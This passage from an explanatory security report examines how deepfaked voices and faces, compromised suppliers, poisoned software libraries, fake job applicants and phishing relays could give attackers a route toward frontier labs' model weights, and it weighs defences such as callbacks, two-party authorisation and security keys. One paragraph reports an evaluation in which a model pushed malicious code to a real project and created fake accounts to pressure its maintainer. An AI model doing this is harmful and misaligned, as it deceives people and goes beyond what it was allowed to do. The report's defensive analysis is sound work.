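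GTG-20006 is the best real evidence that labour matters to states. The group was already very capable and would have had little reason to automate its phishing if staff time were free. It is unclear whether automation helped it reach more victims or only reduced the number of people it needed.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a state would want to contact so many people. Automation saves the most labour in broad campaigns, but employees are also most likely to expose those campaigns. A state can avoid much of this trade-off by using models to research everyone and then having its best officers write to five people, because employees can't report a profile they have never seen.

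## Can a cloned voice or face pass for a lab executive?

A cloned voice can pass for a lab executive in a voicemail or a short call. Imitating a face in a live video call is harder, but publicly available software can do it. Most people can't reliably spot either kind of fake, so a lab's safety depends mainly on what it lets employees do on the basis of a call.

### How do voice cloning and face replacement work?

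A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that imitates a real person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes two main ways to imitate a voice. In text-based cloning, one model converts a sample of the target's speech into numbers that capture the sound of the voice, and another model uses them to read the operator's text aloud in that voice. In voice conversion, a person speaks and software changes the voice but keeps the words. Text-based cloning suits recorded messages and automated callers, while voice conversion suits a live impostor.

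Neither method needs much recorded speech. *Alania-2* (2026) compared a Turkish text-based system's clones of four speakers with the originals. The similarity score rose from 0.56 with five seconds of speech to about 0.65 with 20 to 30 seconds, but longer samples made the system garble its words. Clean audio mattered more than extra audio, because background noise could make the system skip 29 to 49 percent of words. Live voice conversion may need more speech. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn AI Can Clone Voices Within Minutes* (2025) reports that a system built by NCC Group, a British security company, needs a few minutes.

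In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) released a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Attackers therefore no longer need to clone a voice through an online service, which might log their requests.

The heads of the frontier labs have given many hours of public interviews, far more audio than a voice clone needs. With so much to choose from, an attacker can pick the cleanest half-minute and use a language model to copy the leader's phrasing and opinions from the transcripts. In a company of thousands, many employees may also know the leader's voice mostly from those interviews.

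Because the requirement is so low, other staff are at risk as well as executives. An attacker could clone the voice of Idris, the invented engineer from the earlier example, from one conference talk. His teammate Mara might find a call from him more believable than one from a chief executive who has never phoned her.

Live face replacement software tracks the impostor's face in webcam video and draws the target's face over it, matching the impostor's expressions and head movements. The meeting program receives the altered video as if it came from an ordinary camera. The technique requires a single public photo of the target and a consumer graphics card, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026).

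### Can listeners tell a clone from the real person?

The test closest to a lab leader's situation is Tang and Groh's *VIPBench* (2026), which used interviews and podcasts featuring 100 American public figures. Its 1,290 participants listened to pairs of recordings that averaged about 12 seconds each. The first was a genuine recording of one of the figures, and participants judged whether the second came from the same person.

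| Second recording | Judgments of "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same genuine recording | 91% |
| A different genuine recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A genuine recording of a different person of similar age and background, and the same gender | 26% |

The clones did only ten percentage points worse than genuine recordings, partly because people are bad at matching unfamiliar voices. In 78 percent of judgments, the listener did not correctly name the first speaker. An employee who gets an unexpected call has a harder task than these listeners, because the employee has no genuine recording to compare the voice with and the caller has already given a familiar name.

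Knowing a person may not help much in spotting a clone of them. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37 percent of cases.

People also struggle to tell whether a voice is synthetic at all. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with the openings of phone scams. Twenty-two people heard 16 clips, half spoken by AI and half by humans reading the same scripts, and classified 37.5 percent correctly. The score is low partly because participants could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. But participants also showed almost no ability to tell the clips apart on a separate measure, which compared how often they labelled AI clips "AI" with how often they gave human clips the same label.

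The participants took "ums" and pauses as signs of a human speaker, but the scripts for both the AI and human clips included them. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Reading from a script may have made the human speakers sound artificial. Participants who had taken security training got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group. The AI voices were stock voices, so the experiment did not test how well a cloned voice imitates a specific person.

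Listeners did somewhat better in older studies. According to a summary by Sun and colleagues, listeners spotted synthetic speech about 73 percent of the time in a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues, and were right about 60 percent of the time in a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues. A 2024 meta-analysis of 56 deepfake studies found that human accuracy was near chance. These studies used different voices and tasks, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how fast clones improved.

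### Recorded messages

A recorded message is the easiest fake to make, because the attacker can discard bad versions and doesn't have to answer questions. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages, often to reach other officials. Soon afterwards, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. US officials told reporters that the attempts failed. The government attributed the voices to AI without publishing technical evidence, so outsiders can't check how the impostors made them.

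A similar attempt failed in 2024, when dozens of employees at Wiz, a cloud-security company, received a voice message that imitated their chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, and asked for their login details. Rappaport said that the attackers had cloned his voice from a conference talk, and that staff noticed because he sounds different in everyday conversation. There is no well-documented case of this kind of attack against a frontier lab. The group that impersonated an Anthropic employee in 2026 did so by email.

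Fake recorded video has also become hard to recognise. In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues showed people muted five-second clips of a single person speaking. The viewers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 76.0 percent of the genuine clips but 52.6 percent of the AI-generated ones. They called clips from one generator, which starts from a real image, fake 25 percent of the time, about as often as they called genuine clips fake. Results vary by generator. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), which tested 87 people on general scenes, clips that started from an image were the easiest fakes to spot, and viewers identified 79 percent of them.

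The downloadable generators in Shykula and colleagues' study took 3 to 33 minutes to make each clip on a powerful data-centre chip. That is too slow for live conversation, but an attacker can pass off a prepared video as a live meeting. This is probably what happened to Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with what looked like senior managers and transferred $25 million to five bank accounts, as described in Biometric Update's *Audio cloning can take over a phone call in real time*.

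*Deepfake attacks surge as criminals target trust, not systems* (Mashabane, 2026) quotes a security manager as saying that the employee was the only real person on the call. This fits the other accounts but doesn't explain how the fake colleagues worked. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from public videos. If so, the Arup case is weak evidence that criminals could hold a live conversation through a fake face in 2024.

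Automatic detectors are a poor defence against recordings from new generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfectly separating fake from genuine videos scores 100. The detectors scored 76 to 94 on an older collection of videos but only 44 to 70 on new ones. Retraining one detector on clips from a new generator raised its average score from 76 to 82, but retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered the score to 72. A lab can't assume that a detector will work against a generator it wasn't trained on. Tang and Groh also expect that typical software for recognising people by voice would accept clones as the genuine speaker.

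### A live impostor

Unlike a recording, a person speaking through a cloned voice can answer questions. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* reports that NCC Group's researchers made such calls to real organisations as part of security assessments. (Vishing, or voice phishing, is social engineering by telephone or voice message.) The researchers obtained confidential information and persuaded people in key operational roles to act on their requests. These calls are good evidence that live cloning can work on real employees, but they don't show how often it works or whether an uncloned voice would have worked as well.

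According to Sun and colleagues, voice conversion changes the sound of a voice but doesn't reliably change the accent. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments in which accent affected whether listeners thought two recordings came from the same person. A foreign intelligence officer might therefore need a native speaker to make the call, and that person would have to know enough about the lab to answer a few questions from an engineer convincingly.

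Defenders can also test live video by asking the caller for random gestures, such as turning the head, and looking for flaws in the image. Firc and colleagues tested their software for doing this. They recorded 108 sessions in which six people appeared either as themselves or through one of two face-replacement tools. The software wrongly accepted 2 of the 72 fake sessions and wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones.

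That is much better than the detectors did on recorded video. But at a false rejection rate of 11 percent, a lab that checked 10,000 genuine calls a month would reject about 1,100 of them, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The choice of gesture also matters. Covering part of the face with a hand is often suggested, but against one of the tools it made detection worse than asking the person to sit still. The experiment included only six people, so the rates could easily be different elsewhere.

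In November 2026, US authorities charged three people over a scheme that allegedly made large sums through live impersonation with fake voices and video, according to Woollacott's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (2026). The alleged victims included companies, hospitals and banks, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Australian dollars. No court has yet tested how much of the deception depended on AI.

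Surveys are a poor guide to how common deepfake attacks are. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports a finding by the consultancy Gartner that 41 percent of corporate security chiefs had faced deepfake attacks in the past year. The security manager quoted by Mashabane put the share of organisations at 62 percent. Both figures depend on people recognising a deepfake, and Bhatti and colleagues' participants often mistook real human voices for AI.

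### Automated callers

In a fully automated voice-phishing (vishing) call, software transcribes what the victim says, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested such a system on 240 paid volunteers in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, later retitled *Sounds Vishy*.

Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, one of them malicious. The malicious caller asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number or the secretary's password. To get the password, it posed as the company's IT support. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before. The middle two rows and the password column in the table below are calculated from the published reasons why calls failed.

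| Warning given beforehand | Disclosed the secret | Disclosed the password, when asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 60 (77%) | 14 of 20 |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) | 8 of 20 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 of 60 (38%) | 7 of 20 |
| Be careful, because callers have deceived this company before | 20 of 60 (33%) | 6 of 20 |

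Warnings more than halved the disclosure rate, but a third of people still revealed the secret after the strongest warning. Real employees might be more careful, since these volunteers were protecting invented secrets and had been asked to help callers. But the callers used stock voices and a 2023 model, and pauses of around two seconds often revealed that they were AI. None of these experiments tested a current model speaking in the voice of the victim's own boss, the combination that would worry a lab most.

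Recognising the AI did not reliably stop people from disclosing secrets. After the researchers revealed that volunteers had been talking to AI, 82 percent said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. The other 43 had not, so at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed a secret were among those who said they had noticed. Some may have realised only in hindsight, or noticed only in a later call. But many honest companies use automated callers, so recognising a synthetic voice doesn't tell an employee whether the request is legitimate.

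The malicious calls cost about $0.39 each, so calling 5,000 employees would cost about $2,000. This would replace some 150 hours of human conversation, but a state could easily pay people to make the calls. The larger advantage of an automated system is that it can make many calls at once, before a warning spreads. But calling thousands of people would also give each of them a chance to report it.

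### Checking who is calling

The simplest check is to hang up and call the supposed caller back on a known number. This works however good the clone is, because the real executive answers. In Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, 48 of the 116 people who withheld the secret deferred the request rather than refusing it outright, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email, and the automated caller gave up.

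The number an employee calls to verify a request has to come from the company's own directory. When one volunteer asked the automated caller for a phone number, the model invented one. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* describes how, in the alleged $129 million fraud, an email that appeared to come from a bank's chief executive named an outside lawyer for the employee to call. The fraudsters had also prepared an answer that made checking with a colleague feel like disobeying the boss. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, the fake lawyer would say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet.

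A callback can also fail, because few engineers have the chief executive's number and an attacker may control the executive's phone. A lab could solve the first problem with a staffed desk that confirms unusual requests.

Agreed code words let staff verify a caller without a second call, but they suit small groups. A word that thousands of employees know will leak, and an employee who says it to an impostor reveals it. A question about something private can serve the same purpose. In 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive and asked which book he had recently recommended. The caller hung up. Staff would need a harder question for a lab leader who discusses favourite books on podcasts, because an AI agent could find that answer.

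Signed internal channels verify executives by their accounts instead of their voices. If company policy requires executives to make requests through a chat or video system with a secure login, an impostor on an ordinary phone line can't comply. This protects staff only if they refuse requests that arrive any other way, and it fails if the attacker has taken over the executive's account or a logged-in device.

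### Rules that no voice can override

All of these checks require an employee to decide that a call needs checking. A lab can avoid relying on that decision by ruling that no voice or face, genuine or fake, can authorise a sensitive action. Suppose someone who sounds exactly like the chief executive orders Mara to copy a weight file to an outside server. If the storage system enforces two-party authorisation, Mara can't copy the file on her own, even if she believes the caller.

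This defence doesn't weaken as clones improve, because the system ignores voices altogether. Even the real chief executive can't authorise anything over the phone. An attacker has to obtain the approvals instead, which may mean deceiving a second person or stealing someone's credentials. A lab that relies on staff to spot fakes, by contrast, faces more risk with every better voice model.

Brinsa reports that the alleged fraud at the New York bank persuaded an employee to authorise a payment of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office then stopped the transfer.

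A written rule is weaker than one built into software, because people make exceptions for their boss. A third of the most strongly warned volunteers in the automated-call experiment still gave away a secret. Software that blocks file transfers can't stop an engineer from explaining a training method to a familiar voice. The same rule has to cover indirect routes to the weights, such as a call asking the help desk to reset an account. It also has to apply to real executives, because staff who often see the boss get an exception by phone will expect to grant the next one.

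## Are suppliers and job applicants an easier way in than staff?

Suppliers are often easier to compromise than a lab's own staff, but they usually have less direct access to the model weights. In the cases made public since late 2025, people who went through suppliers obtained customer lists, training data, access to models and, at OpenAI, some credentials from internal code. Nobody has reported that any of them reached the weights. Getting hired under a false name takes longer, but it gives a spy a legitimate account without having to steal one.

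The public record may exaggerate the difference between suppliers and staff. A company whose vendor loses customer data often has to tell those customers, whereas a lab that falls for a phishing email can sometimes keep it private. Still, SweetSpecter's emails never reached OpenAI's corporate inboxes, while malicious code from outside software projects ran on OpenAI's machines twice in 2026.

A supplier is any outside firm or person a lab depends on. Attackers target suppliers because they may hold the lab's data, have a login to its systems or write software it runs, but lack a comparable security team. Service vendors, such as analytics companies, mostly hold data. Contractors who rate or test models have accounts that can query them. Open-source maintainers look after freely available code, and many have no contract with the labs that run it. An attacker can work out some of these relationships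 from public pages, as with Mara's lab and its vendor Pellworth.

### Service vendors

In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its API, through which developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. According to *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack* (Paganini, 2025), Mixpanel had detected a smishing attack (phishing by text message). The attacker therefore probably got in by deceiving a Mixpanel employee. Nobody has reported any use of AI.

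OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the stolen data may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account IDs. The attacker did not get passwords, chats, API keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter security requirements for all its vendors.

A list like this is mainly useful for further deception. OpenAI warned customers to expect convincing emails in its name, but an attacker could also use the list against OpenAI. SweetSpecter had posed as ChatGPT users who needed support, and a complaint with a real customer's name and account ID would be harder to dismiss. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days after discovering the intrusion, and OpenAI published its warning the next day. Until then, an attacker could have used the list without the people on it knowing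 it had been stolen.

AI has already made some vendor breaches more damaging, mostly by helping attackers after they break in. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes criminals who used Claude and had suspected links to ShinyHunters, an extortion group. One of them broke into a provider of online business software and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Without them, a small gang would have struggled to go through so many companies' data before the provider noticed. A lab that shares a vendor with hundreds of other firms could now lose data to an attacker who wasn't targeting it.

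### Open-source maintainers

The clearest case of deception involves Axios, a free software library that helps programs communicate with web services (unrelated to the news outlet). In March 2026, attackers spent about two weeks deceiving its lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's own account at length.

The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, busy channels and what the maintainer later presumed were fake profiles of its team and of other open-source maintainers. They then held a video meeting that seemed to include several people. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a notice that something on their computer was out of date and installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote control of the computer and access to the account used to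 publish Axios. Datadog Security Labs reports that the account had two-factor authentication switched on, but this didn't help once the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer.

The attackers published the first malicious version shortly after midnight GMT on 31 March. Users began to report it within about 40 minutes, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another volunteer noticed the deletions and contacted npm, the service that distributes the library, which removed the malicious versions less than three hours after the first one appeared. According to TechInformed, the two affected release lines are normally downloaded more than 180 million times a week in total, or about three million times in three hours, though many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

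Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. *The Axios Maintainer Post-Mortem Confirms UNC1069's Playbook*, a post by a member of Google's threat intelligence team, notes that the group had used AI-generated deepfakes and fake video calls in earlier operations. The group may have used AI-generated deepfakes here too, but nobody has shown this. The maintainer wrote that the attackers had cloned the founder's likeness, which could mean anything from copying a profile photo to live face replacement.

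OpenAI was among those that downloaded the malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the code ran in the automated process that signs its Mac apps, where it had access to the certificate that marks an app as genuine. Anyone who stole that certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained it, but replaced it anyway. The company found no evidence that they had taken user data or intellectual property.

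By deceiving one maintainer, the attackers had put hostile code inside a frontier lab without anyone at the lab opening a message. There is no sign that they were looking for OpenAI in particular. With so many downloads, they could expect to reach many companies and decide afterwards which to pursue.

Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which the attackers got further. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how a malicious package infected two employees' devices. The malware used the employees' access to enter some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and steal a limited number of credentials. OpenAI replaced the credentials and found no sign that anyone had misused them. The attack reached roughly the point in the earlier example where the intruder in Mara's account starts looking for passwords that lead closer to the weights. OpenAI did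 not report that the attackers had deceived anyone or used AI.

Models can now attempt this kind of deception themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during a July evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI said this caused no real-world harm.

People appear to have used the same tactic against XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Several accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to accept help. The person who stepped in later added a backdoor, which a Microsoft engineer discovered almost by chance in March 2024. The operation took more than two years of work on a single project. A model could keep up similar correspondence with hundreds of maintainers, most of whom are easy to find because they work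 in public.

### Contractors

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that the company confirmed a breach in April 2026.

BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* traces the breach to a software compromise by TeamPCP, a hacking group. The group exploited a misconfigured workflow at Trivy, a security scanner, to obtain the token needed to publish LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. It then released two malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that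 the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not explain how the gang got the data, so a connection between the poisoned library and the theft is likely but unproven. None of these accounts mentions the attackers deceiving an employee or using AI.

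Unconfirmed reports suggested that the stolen data included datasets used by Mercor's customers and details of their secret projects. Labs would then have lost know-how rather than weights, but OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) notes that the theft was enough for Meta to halt its work with Mercor.

The data could also help someone impersonate Mercor's experts. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, raised this possibility and noted that Mercor collects biometric data to verify the experts' identities. Lapsus$ also published samples that included two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If the gang has many such recordings, it could sell an attacker a voice to clone, along with the face and work history of someone a lab's staff expect to hear from.

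Other contractors can use a lab's models directly. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, contractors rate and test model answers. The company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that about 50,000 people on these platforms had used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped them from recording suspicious conversations for review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

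Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the lower tier of weapon-seeking attackers it plans for. It thought such an attacker could probably have been hired by one of them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Fifty thousand people is ten times the workforce of a 5,000-person lab, so the weakest vendor hiring process may matter more than the lab's own.

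Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for the most worrying ones. It flagged 1,197, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A few contractors at data-labelling vendors went beyond their assignments, exploiting a flaw to get an API key and using several models, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

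A state with an API key could query or distil a model that the public can't use, but it would still have to break into the lab to copy the weights.

| Case | How the attackers got in | Did they deceive someone? | Did they use AI? | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Text-message phishing | Probably a Mixpanel employee | None reported | Details of OpenAI customers |
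| Mercor, March 2026 | Poisoned LiteLLM library, probably | None reported | None reported | Up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to Lapsus$ |
| Axios, March 2026 | Fake company and video meeting | Yes, the lead maintainer | Possibly, for a deepfake | OpenAI's app-signing process |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Poisoned library | None reported | None reported | Two OpenAI employees' devices and some internal credentials |
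| Anthropic's contractors, spring 2026 | A flaw that yielded an API key | None reported | None reported | Use of Mythos Preview and other models |

The attackers clearly or probably deceived someone in only two of these five cases, and they may not have used AI in any of the five. Suppliers are already a serious weakness for labs, and AI-assisted deception would add to it, but most of the damage so far has come from misconfigured software and stolen credentials, which better-written messages don't cause.

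### Applicants with false identities

An attacker who gets hired doesn't have to steal a login. In its 2026 share filing, which Constantin quotes, Anthropic warned investors that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted the company and that it expected more to do so. The filing does not state how many applied, how many were hired or who sent them.

North Korea runs the largest known scheme of this kind. Its workers take remote technology jobs under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn wages for the government. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of them had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and interviews, and do the work. These workers appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without the model, yet they kept jobs at large American companies.

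This is stronger evidence that AI made a difference than most state hacking cases provide. If these people couldn't have done the job alone, the model was essential rather than just convenient. North Korea previously had to train each worker for years, which limited how many it could place. With a capable model, it needs someone who can follow instructions and appear on camera, and live face replacement can help with the camera appearances.

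Frontier labs are harder to fool than most employers because their interviews are demanding and often partly in person, and colleagues would notice if a storage engineer couldn't discuss storage fluently. But labs also have plenty of less specialised jobs, and their vendors have many more. An applicant Anthropic would reject might be hired by a labelling company and be working with Anthropic's models within weeks.

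Most of the known North Korean workers seem to want money, and nobody has publicly identified one at a frontier lab. An intelligence service that wanted model weights would choose its applicant more carefully, because a hire who got the right job would be worth the effort. It could send a well-qualified engineer with a real degree, in which case AI would add little.

### Recruiters who don't exist

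Attackers can also deceive staff by offering them jobs. In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They gained one of their footholds through a fake job interview. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

The operation began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered copy of a developer tool. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the attackers had used an advertisement to place the copy above the real tool in a search engine's results. Binance caught the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else was on the team, the kind of information about access that is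 hard to infer from public sources.

In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company messaged the engineer on a recruitment platform. Several rounds of interviews and a video call with a supposed chief executive followed. The interviewers asked the engineer to download a coding test, which contained malware.

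*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's security software missed the malware and that the attackers removed traces of the break-in. On 20 October they used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they used one developer's credentials on the other's computer to start the transfers. They took the first batch of currency, 233 million XRP, in four minutes.

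No public account establishes that the interviewers used AI to deceive the engineer. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was Binance's AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. A few people with a plausible website and enough patience could have run the interviews. AI would matter more if the group wanted to interview hundreds of engineers at once.

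Binance had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts during the year, including fake interviews and malicious video-meeting tools. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 58 attempts would be 69 percent. A lab facing that many attempts needs defences that still work after one succeeds.

Lab engineers are good targets for this pretext because real recruiters write to them constantly and often offer very large salaries. Salary research of the kind UNC2970 did with Gemini would help an impostor make a believable offer. Requests that would seem suspicious from a colleague, such as a request to run unfamiliar code, are normal in a technical interview. An engineer who is secretly looking for a new job is also unlikely to ask the current employer's security team whether the recruiter is genuine.

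Stealing weights would take longer than stealing cryptocurrency because the files are large, so a lab would have more time to respond. But Binance was still losing money nearly four hours after the first transfer, partly because it had to invent procedures during the attack for revoking the attackers' authorisations. A lab that has rehearsed cutting off an account would make better use of the extra time.

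### Which checks would keep them out?

**Limits on vendors** reduce what an intruder gains by breaking into one. The technician at Pellworth, for example, needs a login to the lab's servers only during repairs, so the lab could issue a new one each time, restrict it to the monitoring system and cancel it the same day. The lab can also send vendors less data. An analytics company can usually count visitors by random ID, and if OpenAI had sent Mixpanel only those IDs, the thief would have found no names or email addresses.

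Such limits do little against a poisoned library, which runs with the permissions of whatever machine installs it. OpenAI blamed the Axios incident on a workflow that accepted new code automatically instead of requiring a fixed, known version, and had no minimum waiting period for new packages. A one-day wait would have prevented it, because npm removed the malicious versions within three hours. OpenAI then began introducing waiting periods across the company, but the two devices infected in May had not yet received the new settings.

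Waiting to install updates works only if somebody else discovers the problem first. The XZ release containing the backdoor was public for about five weeks before anyone noticed, so a wait of a few days would not have helped. Long waits delay urgent security fixes, so a lab needs a way to make exceptions for those.

**Checking identity in person** is the best defence against a fake applicant whom the employer would otherwise meet only online. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check. The worker had used an AI-altered photograph, and had passed the background check by using a stolen American identity. Comparing the applicant's face with an original passport in person would have made the deception much harder.

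The check has to cover the person who does the work, since one person could attend the meeting and another could log in every morning. The check is easier to require for a few thousand employees than for 50,000 contractors spread across many countries. A lab could reasonably require it for contractors who test unreleased models and accept weaker checks for those who only rate fixed sets of answers.

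**Sending laptops only to verified addresses** is meant to counter a trick used by North Korean workers. They often have their employers send laptops to an accomplice in the United States, who keeps them running at home while the workers control them from abroad, so the logins appear to come from an American house. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run such a "laptop farm" in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme had helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies.

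A request to send the laptop somewhere other than the address on the applicant's documents is a useful warning. Checking the address is a weak barrier on its own, because an accomplice can live at the one on the documents. New staff could collect their laptops in person when the lab checks their passports, but an accomplice might still plug the machine in afterwards, so the lab would also have to look for remote-control software.

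**Staged access** means giving new staff few permissions at first and more over time. It limited the damage at KnowBe4, where a new hire's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The security team isolated the machine within about half an hour, and the account had access to little beyond what a new employee needs for training. The worker had acted too early, before gaining wider access, as a thief after wages or a quick ransom may well do.

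Delaying access for new hires would lose a lab some of their work, since it hires expensive researchers to use its models straight away. The lab could let them run experiments through a restricted interface from the first day and delay only the permissions that would help someone copy weights. Very few new hires need those permissions in their first months.

None of these measures would have protected the engineer at Binance, who was a genuine employee with an established account. To protect someone in that position, the lab needs rules about outside code. It could forbid coding tests on work computers and provide an isolated machine for anyone who has to run unfamiliar software. It could also let staff check a recruiter confidentially and promise not to tell their manager.

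These checks are least likely to catch a real engineer with a genuine passport, good qualifications and a foreign handler. Staged access might hold that person back for a year, but the most capable attackers RAND describes can spend several years on one operation. Anthropic also warns in its filing that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join, and an employee who was honest when they started would have passed every hiring check.

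## What does phishing-resistant authentication stop?

Phishing-resistant authentication stops relay attacks, in which a fake login page passes whatever the victim enters to the real site. The employee logs in with a security key or passkey, which produces a proof of identity that works only on the genuine site. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on the phone or laptop itself. Neither depends on the employee noticing a deception, so a more convincing message does not weaken the protection. Attackers can still get in by routes that avoid the login page, such as infecting a laptop or deceiving the help desk.

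### How does a relay attack get past a code?

Suppose Mara's lab requires a password and a code from her phone to log in. The real login page is at lab.example, and the intelligence service has put a copy at lab-login.example. A message that seems to come from Pellworth, the monitoring-software vendor, leads her to the copy.

Mara types in her password, and the service's software enters it on the real page seconds later. When the real page asks for a code, the copy asks Mara for one too. She types it in, the software passes it on, and the lab's system logs the service in as Mara. The service also receives the session token, so it doesn't need another code until the session ends.

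The same attack works against every common login method that relies on typing or approving something.

| Login method | What Mara does | Why the service can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Types it into the copy | It works for anyone who knows it |
| Texted code | Types in the code that the real site has just sent her | The real site can't tell who typed it |
| App code | Types in the code her phone displays | It stays valid long enough to pass on |
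| Push approval | Taps "approve" on her phone | She is expecting a request, because she thinks she is logging in |
| Push approval with a number | Enters the number from the login page on her phone | The copy displays the number from the real page |

*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the login guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a code copied by hand isn't tied to a particular login session, so it works just as well in an attacker's session. Shorter time limits don't help much. NIST requires app codes to change at least every two minutes and texted codes to expire within ten minutes, but an attacker can relay a code in seconds.

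NIST no longer accepts push approvals that need only a tap, because attackers had been sending people repeated requests until someone approved one to make the requests stop. Having to enter a number prevents Mara from approving a login she knows nothing about, but it doesn't protect her when she believes the login is her own.

As the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) explains, thieves can also get texted codes by tricking a mobile provider into moving the victim's number to another phone. Any of these codes is still better than a password alone, because it stops an attacker who has only a password from an old data leak.

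### How does a security key log someone in?

Security keys and passkeys follow a standard called WebAuthn. Its latest version is *Web Authentication* (2026), from W3C, the main standards body for the web. WebAuthn uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key produces signatures, which the public key can check but not produce.

Mara first has to register her security key. The lab's site sends its domain name to her browser, and the security key creates a new public and private key pair for that domain alone. The private key stays inside the device. The lab stores the public key with her account.

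Each login then has four steps:

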